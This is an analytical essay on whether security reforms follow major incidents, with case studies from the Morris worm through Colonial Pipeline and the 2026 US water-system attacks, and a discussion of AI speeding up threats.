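Birkland thought that only some disasters lead to reform. He found that after earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers arrived with proposals for reducing future damage. Hurricanes had no such community, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. A disaster is therefore more likely to lead to reform when someone has already prepared a solution.

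The popular view would be wrong if institutions often reformed before a disaster, if major incidents often led to no reform, or if the reforms took many years. It would also be weaker if a reform was already under way when the incident happened.

### Four incidents and the reforms that followed

| Incident | Earlier warnings | Reform | Delay | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | A published account of a spy in US military networks | CERT, a team that coordinates responses to attacks | A few weeks | 132 incidents handled in 1989, but no sign that attacks declined |
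| Code Red and Nimda worms, July and September 2001 | A patch for Code Red's flaw, a month before the worm | Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing programme | Six months after Code Red | Serious security bulletins in a server system's first year fell from 62 to 24 |
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Large blackouts in 1996, and an expert panel in 1998 | Mandatory grid standards | Two years to a law, nearly four to enforcement | No equally large US blackout since |
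| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A critical GAO audit in 2018, and an attack on a gas facility | Mandatory security rules for pipelines | Three weeks to the first rules | Unclear |

The fast reforms did not need a new law. The Pentagon's research agency paid for CERT from its existing budget, and Bill Gates could tell Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features.

The last column is the least convincing. CERT handled about 53,000 incidents in 2001, so it may have helped victims recover, but it did not stop attacks from multiplying. Microsoft's result is better evidence. It compares Windows 2000 with Windows Server 2003, the first server system to benefit from much of the new programme. But the programme did little for software customers had already installed. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a Microsoft database program, although a patch had been available for six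 months. The worm disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for nearly five hours, though the reactor was shut down at the time.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. A software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room, so for more than an hour the operators did not realise they were losing control of the system. The failures then spread across eight states and Ontario.

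American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated the industry's reliability rules. The rules were voluntary, so breaking them carried no penalty. The first of the investigators' 46 recommendations was to make such rules mandatory.

The idea was not new. After two large blackouts in the western US in 1996, a panel advising the Department of Energy recommended it, and in 2000 the Senate passed a bill to carry it out, but the bill never became law. As Birkland's theory would predict, the later blackout renewed support for an existing proposal.

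Even so, reform was slow. The rules were part of a large energy bill, which stalled in the Senate in November 2003 over an unrelated dispute about a fuel additive. Congress passed a new version in 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in June 2007.

The law also covered cybersecurity, and regulators approved the first mandatory cyber standards for the grid in January 2008. An accident involving trees therefore led to cybersecurity rules for electricity companies. Water companies still lack such rules. The grid standards mainly protect large power stations and transmission lines, and they leave out most local distribution networks, the kind that attackers switched off in Ukraine in 2015.

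It is hard to say how much the standards have helped. The US and Canada had blackouts on this scale in 1965 and 2003, two in 38 years. If such blackouts struck at random about once every 19 years, the chance of seeing none since 2007 would be better than one in three, even if the standards had achieved nothing.

### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 the company that runs the largest fuel pipeline in the US found a ransom note on its office computers. The attackers had got in with a stolen password for an old remote-access account that had no second login step. The company shut down the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, part of which the Justice Department later recovered. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and thousands of filling stations ran out.

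The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. GAO reported in 2018 that TSA's pipeline branch had at one point shrunk to one person. TSA's pipeline security guidelines were voluntary until 27 May 2021, when it ordered the most important pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours and appoint a coordinator the government could reach at any time. It added technical requirements in July.

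TSA could act within three weeks because Congress had given it emergency powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It did not have to consult the industry first, which made the July rules worse. Companies complained that many of the requirements did not suit pipelines, and a year later TSA rewrote the rules to specify results instead of methods. It did not propose a permanent regulation until November 2024, three and a half years after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

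The Colonial Pipeline attack supports the popular view that reform comes only after a major incident better than the blackout does, because reform followed quickly and nobody had seemed close to imposing it beforehand. The attack also caused disruption that millions of people noticed, though it killed no one. But there is little public evidence that the new rules have made pipelines harder to hack.

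### Water companies were attacked and still have no such rules

The Cipher Brief's *Cybersecurity Official*, written after the SolarWinds espionage campaign was discovered in December 2020, notes that water plants, like oil and gas pipelines, had no federal cybersecurity requirements. It calls for enforceable rules in both sectors, and pipelines got them within months.

The water sector also had many warnings. Iranian hackers broke into the controls of a small dam in New York State in 2013, and ransomware hit water facilities in Nevada, Maine and California in 2021. In July 2021, according to Sabin, Senator Angus King told Congress that the weaknesses of American water utilities were "an extremely dangerous situation". Yet in the infrastructure law it passed later that year, Congress paid more attention to cybersecurity in energy and transport than in water, according to a critical commentary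 in The Washington Post (2022).

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make states check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, their regular inspections of water systems. Because it had no clear power to set cybersecurity rules for water, it relied on a new interpretation of existing regulations. Three states sued, two water industry associations joined them, and a court put the policy on hold. EPA withdrew the policy in October.

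Some of the industry's objections were not selfish. CyberSecurity Magazine (2022) reported a year earlier that water companies considered sanitary surveys the wrong tool. Inspectors who know about pipes and chlorine may know little about networks. But nothing replaced the policy, and six weeks after EPA withdrew it, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania.

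In January 2024 a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed to have hacked the water system of Muleshoe, Texas. The White House and EPA responded by urging governors to prepare plans by 28 June, according to The Cipher Brief's *What Are Adversaries Doing in the U.S. Water Supply*. A task force then recommended closer cooperation, training for managers and support suited to each utility's size (Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force, 2025). These recommendations were sensible but voluntary. In January 2026 the sector still had no comprehensive set of basic cybersecurity requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *Understanding the Cybersecurity Risks Flooding the Water and Wastewater Systems Sector* (2026).

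The size of the incident may explain part of the difference, since the Aliquippa attack caused no water shortages elsewhere. Legal authority probably mattered as much, because TSA could issue orders immediately, while EPA's first attempt to impose requirements was challenged in court.

### Reform without a disaster

The clearest counterexample is the repair of the year-2000 problem. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Businesses and governments fixed most of the important ones in time, and the US Department of Commerce put the American cost at about $100 billion. Critics later pointed out that countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Some of the money was probably wasted, but those countries also benefited from repairs to software that everyone used.

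The year-2000 problem was unusually easy to act on. Everyone knew the date, nobody doubted that unrepaired programs would mishandle it, and each company would be harmed by its own neglect. An attack on a waterworks, by contrast, has no known date and may never come. A legal deadline could add some urgency, which is one reason it is unfortunate that the Pentagon's zero trust guidance sets none for operational technology.

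Even a fictional incident can draw attention to computer security. In the film WarGames, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked his top general whether something like that could really happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the general replied a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security fifteen months after he saw the film.

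The film was only one of the influences on the directive. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned of the same dangers in 1967 and had advised the screenwriters. In the summer the film came out, the FBI also caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The reform partly failed, because Congress objected to the role the directive gave the National Security Agency in protecting civilian computers. In 1987, Congress gave most of that job to the agency now called NIST.

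### The trouble with counting successes

Lists of security reforms tend to start from famous incidents, which makes incidents seem more likely to lead to reform than they are. Suppose ten of 100 serious incidents each lead to one reform, and five other reforms happen without an incident. Two-thirds of reforms then follow an incident, but only 10% of incidents lead to reform.

Serious incidents are also so common that most reforms would come soon after one by chance. If incidents occur at random, three times a year on average, there is a 78% chance of at least one in the six months before any given date. A historian looking for a reform's trigger will therefore usually find a recent incident, even if it didn't cause the reform.

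How long a reform takes depends on which incident one counts from. In February 2011 a freeze caused rolling blackouts for more than three million customers in Texas. Federal investigators recommended that power companies protect their plants against the cold, but Texas did not require it. In 2021 another freeze killed more than 200 people, and within four months the state passed a law requiring this protection, about ten years after the first freeze.

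Looking only at incidents leaves out the many warnings that led to neither reform nor disaster. Some were probably mistaken, in which case institutions were right to ignore them. Hindsight also makes the ignored warnings that came true seem more obvious than they were.

### What governments and companies did after the 2026 attacks

The attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 are an ongoing test of the theory. They were sudden, and people in at least 12 states heard about them at the same time, but the damage was small. In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,800 people, attackers disrupted a pump at the treatment plant, and the crew restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes, according to *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026).

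Lawmakers reacted within weeks. In *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*, Teale (2026) reports proposals for new federal and state funding. The table lists the main national responses.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Does it bind anyone? | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Cyber Shield Act | August | Only if Congress passes it | $600 million a year proposed |
| Order on foreign grid equipment | 26 August | Yes, but bans depend on further findings | None |
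| Open letter from more than 100 companies | 27 August | No | None specified |
| Project Watershed 250 in Texas | 31 August | No | Free services for six months |
| Five-part plan for water | 5 October | No | Federal support proposed |
| Industrial security coalition's report | 17 November | No | More funding recommended |

**The Texas pilot.** Project Watershed 250 connects Texas water utilities with 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, which help them find and fix weaknesses for free. The White House had been preparing the project for months before the attacks began, though it launched while states were still dealing with them (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). The project is useful but covers only one state so far, and officials say they will use its lessons to decide whether to expand it.

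In *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), President Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid. The order doesn't mention the water attacks. Its stated concerns are growing electricity demand from industry and AI, the danger of hidden "digital backdoors" in foreign equipment, and reliance on foreign suppliers.

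The executive order on the U.S. bulk-power system prohibits a purchase of grid equipment only if the energy secretary finds that the equipment has links to a hostile or embargoed country and creates an undue risk. The secretary can also require owners to isolate or remove equipment they already have, after considering whether replacements are available. Phillips, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Executive Order Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System*, describe the order as a framework and not a blanket ban. The American Public Power Association writes that it bans imports of foreign grid equipment, which is too broad.

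The rules are due by 24 December 2026, and recommendations for federal purchasing by 22 February 2027. A similar order from 2020 is a reason for caution. The Department of Energy took until that December to ban certain Chinese equipment at utilities that supply critical defence sites, and President Biden suspended the ban after taking office and later revoked it.

The order would not have helped against the summer's attacks, because it covers neither water systems nor local electricity distribution. The controllers in the August advisory also came from Siemens, a German company, not from a hostile country. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expect the order to make grid projects costlier and slower. If they are right, some old equipment will stay in service longer.

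OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more common and sophisticated within months. The other signatories include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The letter asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and asks governments to pay for defence where essential services can't. It also says AI companies should provide significant funding and hands-on support. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Some, including Anthropic, have promised money or free tools through separate programmes. Many of the signatories sell security products or AI models, so they would gain from the spending they recommend.

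TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late* reports that two senators had proposed the bill by mid-August. It would give the EPA more money and tools and set tiered security standards, so water systems would finally have something like the rules that pipelines have. In October, three security experts proposed a five-part federal plan in CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). They want stronger defences at large utilities, practical help for small ones and federal support for both.

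They have the right priorities, because large and small systems need different things. About 5,000 large and medium-sized systems serve most of the population and could employ security staff. Another 45,000 or so serve 3,300 people or fewer. Divided equally, the bill's $600 million would give each system about $12,000 a year, which isn't enough to pay even one part-time specialist. Teodoro (2026) argues that no grant can secure a utility with a single operator, who may be unavailable when an attack comes. If he is right, small utilities may need to share staff or merge, which would take longer than handing out grants and would probably be less popular.

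The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had already urged CISA in early August to issue a binding directive, according to a George Mason University list of news coverage. Such directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so this one would have set an example for water companies without binding them. In November the coalition published 18 recommendations. The IT Nerd reports that they include stronger requirements for manufacturers to build security into their products, protection for old systems that owners can't patch, and more cooperation between AI developers and infrastructure operators.

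By early December, the attacks had prompted a bill in Congress and a good deal of advice, but apparently no binding rules for water companies. That response is weak compared with 2021, when TSA took three weeks to issue rules. But four months is too short to judge Congress, which took two years to act after the 2003 blackout.

### Will small attacks prompt reform in time?

A minor attack might frighten governments into acting before a catastrophic one, and the Colonial Pipeline attack is the best example. But governments can't rely on getting such a warning, because the attack has to be large enough to get attention without being catastrophic, and attackers don't choose their targets to meet those conditions.

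A simple model shows what the hope depends on. Suppose that each serious attack has a 5% chance of being a catastrophe, and that each of the others has a 10% chance of prompting an effective reform. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the decision to reform is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%

Reforms also take time to work. If three more serious attacks happen before the reform takes effect, the chance of a catastrophe by then rises to about 44%. If lawmakers were three times as responsive, the chance would be about 27%. These numbers are invented, and the real chance that a serious attack becomes a catastrophe may be far below 5%. But in the model, the risk depends heavily on how often small incidents lead to effective action, and the water sector's record on that is poor so far.

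Small incidents can also reassure people. Braham's crew did well to recover in 90 minutes, but a town that hears about it may conclude that hackers are a manageable nuisance. Reforms also tend to focus on the sector that was last attacked. The rules introduced after the Colonial Pipeline attack covered pipelines but not water systems, even though both had the same weaknesses.

### Reform at the pace of AI

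Past reforms took place while the threat was changing fairly slowly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months. The table shows how much that length would grow at that rate during some of the delays described above.

| Past delay | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial attack to first pipeline rules | 3 weeks | About 10% |
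| Code Red to Microsoft's programme | 6 months | 2.4 times |
| Blackout to new law | 2 years | 34 times |
| Blackout to enforceable standards | 3 years and 10 months | About 900 times |

The last two rows are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and an AI that can handle tasks 34 times as long won't do 34 times as much damage. But a reform that takes two years will face very different attackers from the ones that prompted it. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so small groups will have many of the same abilities by then.

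John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo told Sabin that attackers will keep the advantage while defence depends on budget cycles and laws that take years. His company sells automated security, but the history of the grid standards supports his claim. Replacing equipment takes even longer. If a major attack in 2027 led to a requirement for secure controllers in all new installations, and the requirement took four years to become enforceable, as the grid standards did, insecure controllers could still be installed until 2031. If owners kept each controller for 15 years, the last of these would stay in use until 2046.

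Governments can shorten the first part of this delay by preparing before the next incident. The grid reform needed a law, but an agency already had the power to issue the pipeline rules. EPA can already order water systems to fix critical cybersecurity flaws in an emergency, according to CyberScoop, but its authority over ordinary security practices is limited. If Congress gave EPA broader powers and the agency drafted rules now, it could issue them within weeks of an attack, or before one happens. The rules could require utilities to change default passwords and take controllers off the internet.
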